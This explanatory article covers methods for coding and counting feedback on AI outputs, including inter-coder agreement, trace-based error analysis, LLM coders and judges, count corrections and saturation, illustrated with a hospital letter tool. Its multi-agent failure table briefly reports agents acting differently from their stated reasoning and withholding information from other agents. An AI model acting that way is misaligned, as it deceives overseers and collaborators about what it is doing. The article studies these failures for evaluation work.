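Many researchers who work with interviews and observations reject kappa altogether. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke are the psychologists behind reflexive thematic analysis. Their paper *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis* distinguishes it from approaches that try to prove coding accurate. In their view, researchers develop themes by interpreting the text rather than discovering themes already in it, and their subjectivity is a strength of the method. Someone with a different background should read the same interview differently, so it makes no sense to treat the difference as an error.

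*When Antibiotics Are Refused*, a study of patients and health workers in Jordan, followed this approach. A second researcher read six of the early transcripts, and the team used the different readings to question its assumptions and reconsider the boundaries between codes. It didn't try to settle disagreements or calculate agreement.

*Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) argues that measuring agreement between coders can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. Researchers using what *Using a Blended Approach to Thematic Analysis* calls coding reliability approaches often choose their codes in advance, put them in a codebook, and check that coders agree in order to limit individual bias.

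McDonald and colleagues reviewed papers published from 2016 to 2018 at two large conferences on how people use computers. Only about one in nine of the papers that relied on qualitative analysis reported a statistical measure of agreement. They recommend such measures when several people apply an existing codebook or when researchers intend to publish numbers, but advise against them when developing the codes is itself part of the analysis.

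The critics are right that a team can raise its kappa in ways that make the analysis worse. If Leila and Sam defined "Missing information" as "the letter doesn't list an allergy", they would almost never disagree, but they would miss the stopped medicine. In *Tied together like a woven hat*, a 2004 study of how Alaska Natives stay sober, coders had to reach a kappa of 0.90 for 25 broad categories but only 0.60 for 220 narrow ones, because the researchers feared that insisting on very high agreement would make their findings less valid.

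The dispute over kappa is easier to resolve for comments on AI systems than for interviews about sobriety. While analysts are still making up codes, a second person's different reading gives them ideas, and kappa has no use. Once developers count the comments in each category and use the counts to decide what to fix, it matters a good deal whether another coder would have counted 25 or 30.

### One expert and a hundred records

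The best-known version of the method for AI products comes from Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught it to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) starts from traces. A trace is the complete record of one session, including the user's messages, the system's answers and any documents or programs it used.

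One person who knows the subject and the users reads the traces and writes a free-text note about anything that looks wrong. This reviewer should read at least the first 30 traces without help, after which a language model can suggest further examples for the reviewer to accept or reject. The reviewer then groups the notes into failure categories and counts them. About 100 varied traces are usually enough to start, but the reviewer should continue as long as new traces change the categories.

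Their longer guide, *AI Evals*, advises against writing a detailed rubric first, because reviewers who concentrate on a checklist tend to overlook problems that aren't on it. It also tells reviewers to record faults that have nothing to do with the model. If a shop's assistant says an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reviewer should note the missing link even if the assistant has no way of getting one.

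Husain and Shankar call their single reviewer a "benevolent dictator". This might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), another part of their guide, argues that one expert avoids conflicts that can paralyse a team, and that a company that needs five experts to judge one conversation may be trying to make its product do too much. It allows that large organisations working in several fields or cultures may need more reviewers, who should measure their agreement with kappa. When reviewers disagree, *AI Evals* recommends finding the part of the rubric responsible, adding a rule or example and relabelling the affected cases. If they still can't agree, an expert decides and writes down the reason.

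Using one expert makes more sense in Husain and Shankar's approach than it would for the hospital's comments. Their reviewer writes the notes and then sorts them, so nobody has to guess what "a bit off" meant, whereas Leila and Sam have to interpret comments that other people wrote.

Still, a second reviewer is worth involving, because one working alone cannot tell which failures they have missed. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, a guide by another practitioner, reports that kappa between human reviewers is often only 0.2 to 0.3. If that is typical, the list of failures could depend heavily on whom the company appoints. According to the same guide, tired reviewers can miss up to half of the defects after hundreds of samples. These figures come from one practitioner's experience, but they agree with the usability studies in which each evaluator found only about half of the known problems.

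People's standards also change as they read. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* calls this criteria drift, a term from a 2024 study by Shankar and co-authors. A reviewer might ignore long-winded answers in the first 20 traces and start marking them as faults after the fiftieth. This is one of Husain and Shankar's reasons for postponing the rubric. But with only one reviewer, nobody else will notice that the early traces need another look.

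The reviewer can test for drift alone by recoding 30 old traces after a few weeks with the earlier codes hidden. If a second expert is available for a day, having them code a fifth of the traces independently would also reveal categories that only one of the two recognises. A company that will use the counts to decide on a release probably needs both checks, but a small company that can fix a fault the next morning may not need either.

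Two features of Husain and Shankar's version make the counts harder to interpret. They recommend choosing varied traces, which makes unusual requests more common in the sample than in real use. They also suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each trace, because an early error can cause later ones. This makes later failures seem rarer than they are, as does the similar rule in the *Remote Labor Index*.

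### A full application: systems of several agents

In a multi-agent system, several language models work on one task in different roles, such as writing a program and reviewing it. These systems often do little better on benchmarks than a single model. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why.

Six experts took part in the analysis, which began with 150 traces from popular multi-agent systems. They followed grounded theory and let the failure categories come from the traces instead of using a ready-made list. They then tested the categories by labelling traces separately, comparing the results and revising the definitions, and reached a kappa of 0.88. The finished list has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. A language model used it to label 1,642 traces from seven systems, with this result:

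| Failure category | Share of failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
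| Checking the work | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages are shares of all the failures found, so they don't show how often the systems failed.

Developers can use the categories to tell whether a failed system needs a rule for when to stop or a better reviewer. Cemri and colleagues tried two such repairs on ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. Clearer roles improved its success rate by 9.4%, and an extra check of the finished program against the original request improved it by 15.6%. The categories led to these repairs, although a different set of categories might have led to the same ones.

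Some of the labels go beyond what a trace can show. A reader can see in a trace that an agent repeated a step or disobeyed the task's instructions. But placing "Disobeying the task's instructions" under "System design" attributes the failure to the people who built the system, when the underlying model may have been bad at following instructions.

Other researchers have since applied the categories to new failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which groups of agents estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one, pressure to agree silenced an agent that was right. In another, later agents accepted weak evidence from earlier ones without checking it. Both matched existing categories. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates. No single category fitted this well, so the researchers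 chose the closest one. If more such cases turn up, the codebook will need another entry, just as the hospital's codebook would for incomplete recordings.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a separate list of communication failures. Each case can have several labels, since causes often combine, as in the comment about ramipril. The list draws only on conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so it may not cover mistakes that the agents later corrected.

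Even experts do not always agree closely. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had properly established the facts they shared, for example by confirming a count before relying on it. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.398. This doesn't cast doubt on the 0.88, because the tasks and the number of coders differed. Coders may find it harder to agree on whether an agent should have confirmed something than on whether it repeated a step.

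### When the test is at fault

Evaluators who compare an output with an answer key also check the key, without meaning to. In *Evaluation of the Performance of Generative AI Large Language Models*, Giannakopoulos, Kavadella and colleagues (2023) asked four chatbots 20 questions about dentistry. Specialists at a dental school in Cyprus supplied the questions and the evidence for the right answers, and the researchers kept only questions whose answers they considered indisputable. Two experienced teachers graded each reply from 0 to 10 against the key, without knowing which chatbot had written it, and explained their grades in free text.

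ChatGPT-4 came first with an average of 7.2, followed by ChatGPT-3.5 with 5.9, Google Bard with 5.7 and Microsoft Bing Chat with 5.4. All four are long out of date, but the comments still reveal something about the test. The researchers grouped them into three themes: scientific correctness and relevance, quality of content, and language. Under the first, they quote an evaluator who wrote that one item in ChatGPT-4's reply to a question on replacing teeth, "even though not included in the answer key is also correct", and who "would have given an additional mark".

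ChatGPT-4 had apparently lost a mark for a correct answer that was missing from the answer key. One mark from one of two evaluators, on one of 20 questions, would change its average by only 0.025, too little to affect the ranking. But two current models may differ by much less than ChatGPT-4 and Bard did, and an incomplete key penalises any model that gives correct answers the key leaves out. Nobody could have found this problem from the grades alone, because a wrong answer loses a mark in the same way.

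Other comments are harder to place. The evaluators complained that some of Bard's replies addressed patients instead of dentists. The researchers had used scientific language in their questions and expected the same in return, but one question asked for the recommended age for a child's first dental visit, which a parent might also ask. The fault may lie in the chatbot or in a question that doesn't say who is asking. The researchers could find out by adding "I am a dentist" to the question and asking it again.

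An analyst should therefore separate faults in the test from faults in the system. If the dentistry comment went into a category such as "Correctness", developers might try to fix an answer that was already right. Somebody should check the extra item against the evidence, add it to the key and regrade every chatbot's reply to that question. Another chatbot may have lost the same mark without an evaluator mentioning it. The hospital can handle comment 10 similarly, by finding a complete recording and asking the doctor to recheck the follow-up date.

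## Using language models to sort comments

Leila and Sam have coded 200 comments by hand. If every doctor in the hospital starts using the letter-writing tool, there may soon be thousands a month, and a language model could code those in an afternoon. *Position* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 56 studies of thematic analysis with language models. It puts the time needed to find codes and themes in interview transcripts at under 10 minutes for a model, compared with 5 to 8 hours for a person. The review also found no accepted standard for judging the results.

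### Four steps and their errors

A typical set-up has four steps. The model picks out the comments that contain a complaint and summarises each complaint in a few words. It then reads all the summaries and proposes a list of failure categories. Finally, it assigns every comment to one or more of them. With the hospital's comments, each step might go wrong like this:

| Step | What the model reads | What it might produce | The error |
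|---|---|---|---|
| Find complaints | "Lovely letter, once I'd put her allergy back in." | No complaint | Polite wording conceals a missing allergy |
| Summarise | "Says metformin once a day. It's twice." | "Medication inaccuracy" | The summary no longer mentions the dose |
| Propose categories | Several hundred summaries | "Accuracy issues", "Quality concerns" | The names are too bland to suggest a repair |
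| Assign comments | "The recording cuts out after ten minutes." | "Missing information" | A rare fault disappears into a common one |

Errors in early steps carry over into later ones. If the summaries leave out the dose, the model can't propose a category for wrong doses, however good its instructions are. It helps to store the original comment beside its summary, and to have a person read a random sample of the comments in which the model found no complaint. Like a human analyst, the model also needs a way to set aside comments that fit no category.

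Models can also invent quotations. If the hospital asks for three typical comments from each category, one may be something no doctor wrote. A text search will expose an invented quotation, but a person has to check whether a genuine one belongs in the category.

### Comparisons with human analysts

In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) had two human analysts and three LLM coders independently code the same transcript. In the two-hour discussion it recorded, seven people with long-term health conditions talked about a proposed AI tool for exercise advice. The LLM coders were ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a set of ready-made instructions for ChatGPT. Each of the five made 1,240 decisions, judging whether each of ten codes applied to each of 124 passages. Hill and colleagues compared these decisions with those of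 a panel of three researchers.

The LLM coders agreed with the panel on 93.5% of decisions, and the human analysts agreed with it on 92.7%. But the panel applied a code in only 7.8% of decisions, so a coder who never applied any code would have agreed with it about 92% of the time. Both groups missed most of the codes that the panel applied. The LLM coders found 30% of them, and the human analysts found 34%. Both groups had an average kappa of 0.34, which reflects these misses, although a low kappa can be misleading when codes are this rare.

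The study therefore suggests that the models coded about as well as these two analysts, but it doesn't show that they coded well. The comparison with the panel may also be unfair to all five coders, because the panel had written the codes and discussed the difficult passages, while the coders had to apply someone else's codes without discussion.

In a second task, the coders made up their own codes, and a researcher rated from 1 to 5 how well these matched 14 codes from the panel. ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.07, matching the better human analyst, and Claude averaged 3.64, matching the other. QualiGPT averaged 3.93. Only ChatGPT-5 passed the statistical test for being no more than half a point worse than the humans, but 14 codes are too few to conclude that the other two were worse than that. Despite their averages, Claude scored 1 on the fragmentation of care, and QualiGPT scored 1 on the harm done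 by generic advice. Using Claude and QualiGPT together might have covered both codes, since each did well on the one the other missed.

The LLM coders cited 168 passages as evidence for their codes. Two of these, both from QualiGPT, did not support the code at all, and another five supported it only partly. The most common error, made 14 times, was to code something a researcher had said, which the instructions had forbidden. These results come from one long conversation, and short comments about a particular letter may well be easier to code.

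Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, got a result more favorable to the models. They used 15 interviews with software engineers about well-being, which experienced researchers had already coded. For 24 passages, four experts compared a person's set of codes with a model's and chose the better one without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's codes in 58 of 95 choices (61%), but one expert chose them 20 times out of 23 and another only 10 times out of 24. Martinez Montes and colleagues suspect that the experts sometimes chose the models' codes for their polished wording.

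The experts then rated a new batch of the model's codes on eight criteria, from 1 for poor to 4 for excellent. Most ratings were "good". The lowest average, 2.59, was for capturing deeper as well as literal meanings, and the highest, 3.21, was for the model's explanations of why it had selected each passage. But in their written comments, the experts warned that strong explanations sometimes masked weak codes and could lead people to overrate them. Some explanations also relied on assumptions with no basis in the interview.

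So the model earned points under the rubric for the same explanations that made its codes hard to judge. Scores could have revealed this if half the experts had rated the codes with the explanations hidden, but only the comments showed that such a test was worth doing. A hospital that checks an LLM coder's work should hide the model's explanations until the reviewer has decided whether the code is right.

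The comments also mentioned codes that overlapped or split one experience into several pieces. Such splitting can make a serious problem rank lower in a count of failures. For example, forty complaints about missing allergies look less urgent when they are divided into four categories of ten.

Martinez Montes and colleagues also got invented passages from the model with early versions of their instructions. They made the model give the interview and line number for every passage, then checked the passages against the transcripts.

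### Same comments, different instructions

Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, tested how much the instructions matter. At Stanford Hospital, an AI system warned staff when a patient's condition might be getting worse, and staff could type a comment in reply. Most comments explained why the patient was worse or what the team was doing about it, rather than reviewing the AI system. But they were short and full of clinical shorthand, much like the comments on the hospital letters.

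When Jeong and colleagues asked ChatGPT to sort comments about the team's actions into categories without further guidance, its agreement with a human coder was a kappa of 0.42. Kappa rose to 0.73 when they told ChatGPT to act as an expert in coding clinical comments and explained where the comments came from, but fell to 0.60 when they also added worked examples and step-by-step directions. The instructions made less difference for comments about the patient's condition, where kappa was 0.67 with the basic request and 0.76 with all the additions combined.

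Agreement also depended on how the researchers gave ChatGPT the comments. Kappa was about 0.6 to 0.7 when they pasted the comments into the chat as text, but only 0.2 to 0.4 when they uploaded them as a spreadsheet, because ChatGPT then often just matched keywords.

These comparisons used only 40 comments about actions and 70 about patients' conditions. The best instructions for comments about actions had reached a kappa of 0.73, but got only 0.58 in the next check, which used a fifth of the comments. The human coder then discussed the disagreements with ChatGPT, and kappa rose to 0.78 and was also 0.78 for the full set. That figure is probably a bit too high, because the human coder's reasoning had changed during the discussion as well as the model's, and the full set included the comments they had discussed.

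Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, investigated whether such choices can change a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 language models and several wordings of the instructions, which produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels supported.

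About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the most capable models in the study, and half were wrong with the smallest. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. Error rates were highest, approaching 70%, for results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and since better models made fewer errors, current ones probably do better. But even models that coded very accurately sometimes led to a wrong conclusion.

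Baumann and colleagues also tried to get false results on purpose. By trying different combinations of model and wording and picking the right one, they could find a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no real effect. Yet the wording explained almost none of the differences in the risk of error, and no style of instruction was reliably safe. Both findings can be true because a wording that gives the wrong answer to one question may give the right answer to the next.

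Suppose the hospital wants to know whether an update has reduced complaints about missing information. An analyst tries five sets of instructions for the language model, and two show a significant drop. Reporting only one of those two would be misleading, even if the analyst thinks it is the best of the five. The analyst should choose the model and instructions using older comments, before seeing any result for the update, and list the alternatives tried.

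Sometimes it is better to use only human labels. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, while mixing human and model labels without correction gave them 30% to 40% of the time. But 100 labels are often too few to detect a real but small improvement.

### When the model writes the criticism too

An LLM coder needs comments that people have written. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues do without them in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, where a language model criticises the outputs and then sorts its own criticisms. Their method works as follows:

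1. An ordinary automatic metric scores all the outputs, and only those with low scores go on to the next step.
2. For each of these, the model reads the request, the correct answer and the system's output. It writes an analysis, then describes the most important fault in one or two sentences.
3. The model goes through these descriptions one at a time. The first becomes the first failure type, with a short name, a definition and a count of one.
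4. For every later description, the model looks at the current list and decides whether the fault belongs to an existing type. If it does, the count for that type goes up by one. Otherwise the model adds a new type.

The method produces a table of failure types and how often each occurred. To test it, the researchers wrote their own descriptions of the faults in 297 failed outputs from tasks such as translation, school mathematics and answering medical questions. GPT-4o's descriptions matched theirs in 66.3% of cases and Qwen-2.5-32B's in 68.7%, but those from a very small version of Qwen matched in only 30.7%. The researchers used another language model to identify matches, and some of the mismatches were debatable. For one answer, the human description was that the system had hit its length limit, and the model's was that the overview was incomplete. Both were correct, but a developer could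 fix the fault much faster with the human description.

The model did much worse at grouping the faults as people had. Chirkova and colleagues measured this with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.14 on the real faults and 0.73 on artificial data, which the researchers made by having GPT-4o reword a known list of faults many times. Real faults have less obvious boundaries, and about a third of the descriptions GPT-4o was sorting were already wrong. In a pizza-ordering task, the model merged the researchers' categories "Wrong topping" and "Wrong variables" into "Entity Mislabeling", a name too general to show that the faults involved pizza orders.

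For large collections, sorting one description at a time still worked better than grouping them all at once. When GPT-4o grouped all the artificial descriptions at once, its score fell from 1 with 100 descriptions to 0.05 with 1,000. This is a reason for a hospital with thousands of comments not to paste them all into one request and ask for the main themes.

The reports can be useful despite these errors. On a set of questions about dates, a simple system built on a small Llama model scored 4%. The first report listed 29 cases in which a correct response had been marked wrong, for example because the system answered "(A) 10/15/1924" and the answer key contained only "(A)". After the researchers told the system to end with just the letter and explained the date format, the score rose to 30%. The second report showed that the system often lost track of which day "today" was. After another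 change to the instructions, the score reached 62%. Some of this gain came from matching the test's format rather than from understanding dates better.

The method's first step excludes high-scoring outputs, which seriously limits its use for finding failures that a score conceals. The tenant's letter, rated 4 out of 5, might never be examined. The researchers tried asking the model to look at every output and write "no issue" where appropriate, but it made up faults in correct outputs. When they asked for all the faults in an output instead of one, GPT-4o tended to list exactly three, regardless of the output.

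A model's written criticism can still be more useful than its score. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 counselling experts and four LLM judges assess 18 counselling sessions in Japanese, with one AI system playing the counsellor and another the client. All four LLM judges rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by an average of 1.17 to 1.93 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

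The experts' comments criticised the counsellors for giving too much direction and responding to feelings only superficially. The reasons Claude Opus 4.8 gave for its scores were the most similar to these comments. GPT-5.5 also noted formulaic wording and a lack of emotional depth in some sessions, but still rated overall quality 1.53 points higher than the experts did. A developer who saw only GPT-5.5's scores would have thought the sessions were excellent and missed the real weaknesses described in some of its reasons.

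Nobody has measured how much the reasons and comments overlapped. Kiuchi and colleagues did not code the experts' comments, and they describe the comparison as interpretive, not as a statistical test. A reader who looks for similarities between two sets of text will usually find some. The comparison would be more convincing if people coded both sets with the same codebook, without knowing which remarks came from a model.

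### Testing the model before relying on it

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of how to check a model's sorting. The benchmark has 77 everyday tasks for AI agents, such as finding a bag under $75 suitable for a full day of backpacking. An LLM judge scores each part of the result from 1 to 5 and writes a short reason. To find out why agents lost points, the researchers read a random sample of 100 of these reasons, along with the agents' outputs and records of how they had worked, and drew up a list of failure types by hand. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then assigned a type to each of 100 hand-labelled cases and matched the human label in 92 of them. The researchers used it on the remaining cases, more than 2,000, only after this check.

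A result of 92 out of 100 cases is compatible with a true rate between about 85% and 96%. If the researchers had used the same cases to create the failure types, the result is probably also a little too high. An LLM judge wrote all the reasons, so they were likely more uniform than people's comments, and the same model might do worse on the hospital's comments.

An overall figure also doesn't show that every category is reliable, because a type that makes up 2% of cases will appear only about twice in a sample of 100. Huang and colleagues noticed one such weakness only after the model had labelled everything: it was using "other" as a catch-all. They wrote stricter rules and had it relabel the 376 affected cases, and 111 of them moved to the category for needs that the user hadn't spelled out. That category covers faults such as one in GPT-6 Sol's response to someone who wanted to buy a cabin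 in North Carolina and let it to tourists. The model mentioned that the property must be legally eligible but never checked whether local rules allow such lets.

The researchers also asked the model whether agents had considered the need they failed to address. At first it counted vague reminders as proof. A second reading under stricter rules changed 81 of 313 verdicts.

The hospital could follow the same procedure with the 200 comments that Leila and Sam have coded, using half to write the model's instructions and keeping the other half for a final test. It should list the results for each category separately, with extra examples of the rare ones. If the model has proposed its own categories, Yi and colleagues suggest measuring what share of the human categories it also found, how much its categories overlap, and whether it gives the same results when run again.

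### Correcting the count

Even a well-tested LLM coder makes mistakes, and these don't necessarily cancel out. If a fault is rare, many more comments could wrongly receive the label than could wrongly miss it, so the count tends to be too high.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting LLM judges' results with a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The method works the same way for models that code comments. It requires two figures from the hand-coded comments. Sensitivity is the share the model labels among comments that report the fault, and specificity is the share it leaves unlabelled among comments that do not.

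The share of comments that the model labels is made up of correct labels and false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the model labels 14% of 1,000 new comments as "Missing information", with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimate is then:

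(0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.85 = 10.6%

About 106 of the 1,000 comments report missing information, and the model labels 95 of them correctly. It also labels 45 of the other 894 by mistake, for a total of 140. Nearly a third of the labelled comments are false alarms, even though the model's specificity is about 95%. The formula corrects only the total, so someone still has to read the 140 comments to find the 45 mistakes.

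The estimate of 10.6% is less precise than it looks. Suppose the sensitivity and specificity come from the 200 hand-coded comments, of which 40 reported missing information and 160 did not. Lee and colleagues' method, which accounts for the uncertainty in both samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 15%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Coding more comments by hand would narrow the interval, but coding another 10,000 by machine would hardly change it.

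### When the correction fails

The formula can't be used if the coder's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because it then divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states this condition. Such a coder applies the label equally often to comments that report the fault and comments that don't, so its labels give no information about which comments report it.

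The estimate becomes unreliable well before that point. The LLM coders in Hill and colleagues' study had an average sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.98, so the formula would divide by only 0.28. If such a coder labelled 4% of comments, the estimated true share would be 7.1%. But a small test could not rule out a true specificity of 0.97, which would lower the estimate to 3.7%.

The formula can also produce impossible results. If the first coder, whose specificity is 0.95, labelled only 3% of comments, the estimate would be −2.4%. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at 0% and 100%, which is sensible, but a negative estimate may mean that the measured specificity doesn't apply to the new comments.

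Comparing two systems is even riskier. Suppose 10% of the comments on the old version of the letter tool report omitted information, and the model, with the same error rates as before, labels 13.5%. The hospital then installs a new version, and the true share rises to 12%. But the doctors are now tired of explaining and just write "allergy??", so the model's sensitivity falls to 0.60 and it labels only 11.6%. If the hospital corrects both figures using the old error rates, it gets 10% for the old version and 7.8% for the new one, and would wrongly conclude that the tool has improved.

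Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. Two LLM judges marked biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. With both judges, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was higher for Qwen's answers than for Gemma's (0.38 against 0.09 with one judge, and 0.53 against 0.18 with the other). A corrected comparison that used the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, the correction sometimes made the comparison worse.

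*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* relied on a similar assumption when it used a language model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points.

In that 2026 study, the model had a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97, but the researchers measured these only on pairs that included a comment by an AI reviewer. They used the same figures for pairs in which people had written both comments, and acknowledged that this assumption was plausible but untested. The hospital can avoid a similar assumption if Leila and Sam code a fresh sample of comments on each version of the tool before anyone compares the versions.

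## How common and how serious each reported problem is

Suppose the hospital's doctors review 1,000 letters from the AI tool and comment on 400 of them. In 250 of these comments they complain about something, and in 50 they complain about missing information. Once the hospital has corrected the count for coder error, it could publish any of three percentages:

| Share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
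| All letters | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| All comments | 50 / 400 | 12.5% |
| Comments with a complaint | 50 / 250 | 20% |

All three figures are correct, but someone who reads "missing information: 20%" without the denominator may think that one letter in five leaves something out. The second figure is the mention rate, the share of comments that report the fault. None of them measures prevalence, the share of letters that have the fault.

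To estimate how common the fault is, someone has to check randomly chosen letters for it, whether or not a doctor commented on them. Suppose a family doctor compares 200 random letters with the recordings and finds that 24 omit something important. That is 12%, though the true figure could easily be from 8% to 17%. At 12%, about 120 of the 1,000 letters have the fault, and the hospital's doctors reported only 50 of them.

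The evaluators may have overlooked the other 70 omissions, because nothing on the page shows that an allergy is missing. They may also have noticed some but been too tired to write a comment, or mentioned only a worse problem in the same letter.

Evaluators are more likely to mention some faults than others, so mention rates can rank faults in the wrong order. Suppose wrong dates and missing allergies each occur in 40 of 1,000 letters, but doctors report 90% of the wrong dates and only 30% of the missing allergies. The doctors will then write 36 comments about dates and 12 about allergies, and a developer might conclude that wrong dates are three times as common.

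The denominator can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose an update makes the letters less wordy, so comments with a complaint fall from 250 to 150 per 1,000 letters, while complaints about missing information fall from 50 to 45. Missing information then rises from 20% to 30% of the comments with a complaint, although doctors report it slightly less often. Dividing by all the letters is a safer way to track a fault from month to month, as long as doctors still comment as readily as before.

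### How many outputs it takes to hear about a fault

If a fault affects 5% of letters and doctors mention it in 60% of those cases, the chance that any one letter leads to a mention is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. The chance that it doesn't is 0.97, and the chance that none of n letters does is 0.97 multiplied by itself n times. With p for the chance of a mention per letter, the chance of at least one mention is therefore:

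1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 99 letters, this comes to 1 − 0.97⁹⁹, or about 95%. If doctors mentioned every case, p would be 0.05 and 59 letters would be enough. The hospital needs 40 more letters because doctors don't mention four cases in ten.

Nielsen and Landauer's 1993 model uses the same formula. Lewis and Sauro's *How Many People Do You Need to See Trip on Your Carpet* gives its results for small usability tests. Five participants will reveal about 97% of the problems that affect half of all users, but only 41% of those that affect one user in ten and 5% of those that affect one in a hundred. With ten participants, the last two figures rise to 65% and 10%.

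The title refers to a party where a guest trips on the edge of a carpet. The host doesn't need to see four more guests trip before fixing it. Similarly, if one doctor reports a wrong dose and the recording confirms it, the hospital doesn't need more reports to know the fault exists. The formula is for planning, before anyone knows what the faults are.

It also works only if the letters are independent, and letters reviewed by the same doctor are not. Suppose 60% of doctors report this fault whenever it occurs and the other 40% never do. If 99 doctors review one letter each, the chance that someone mentions the fault is still 95%. If three doctors review 33 letters each, it falls to about 87%, partly because all three may be the kind who never report it. Asking many doctors to review a few letters each is therefore better than asking a few doctors to review many.

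### When nobody has mentioned a fault

Suppose no doctor has reported a letter that contains another patient's details. The hospital can't conclude that this never happens, but it can work out how common such reports could be. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n letters is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

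(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For more than about 30 letters, the solution is very close to r = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 1,000 letters and no reports, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3 in 1,000.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) used the rule to warn surgeons against overconfidence. They looked at published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gall bladder. None of the surgeons had reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. But the series varied so much in size that the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 according to one and 12 in 100 according to another. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on a single series like these.

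For comments, the rule limits the rate of reports, not the prevalence of the fault. If doctors would report 60% of the letters with another patient's details, the upper limit for prevalence is 0.3% / 0.6 = 0.5%. If they would report only 10%, it is 3%, or 30 letters in 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. *Missing data as data* similarly notes that an absence of reported burglaries is much more reassuring when 99% of a city's population has answered than when 10% has. The hospital should likewise exclude from n any letters that nobody read.

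The upper limit is not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that researchers should also use whatever else they know about the event, and that cautious upper limits can cause problems in later calculations. Suppose the hospital lists ten serious faults that nobody has reported in 1,000 letters and assumes a rate of 0.3% for each. It would expect about 30 seriously faulty letters in the next 1,000, despite seeing none in the last 1,000, and might spend money on imaginary faults that should go toward fixing real ones. If the tool opens only one patient's file at a time, the hospital should take into account that a mix-up between patients is probably much rarer than 0.3%.

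### When new comments stop adding categories

The rule of three applies to a fault that somebody has already thought of. Analysts also need to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of fault, and they usually stop at saturation, when new comments no longer seem to need new categories. Leila and Sam might stop once 20 comments in a row fit their codebook. But by the same reasoning as before, the chance that the next comment needs a new category could still be as high as 14%. It could be even higher if they stop at the first such run, because that run may just be luck.

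*A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes a more explicit rule for when to stop interviewing. The analyst counts the themes in the first few interviews, then divides the number of new themes in each later group by that total. In the paper's example, the first four interviews contain 37 themes. Interviews 5 and 6 add seven (19%), interviews 6 and 7 add four (11%), and interviews 7 and 8 add one (3%). An analyst who had chosen a 5% threshold would stop at this point.

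They tested the rule by drawing 10,000 random samples from each of three sets of real interviews. Under the strictest threshold, analysts stop only after two or three interviews with no new codes. Even then, the typical sample lacked 10% to 31% of the codes in the full set. The gap was largest in the study with the most varied participants, women in Kenya and South Africa. The real gaps may be larger, because the full sets probably didn't contain every possible code either.

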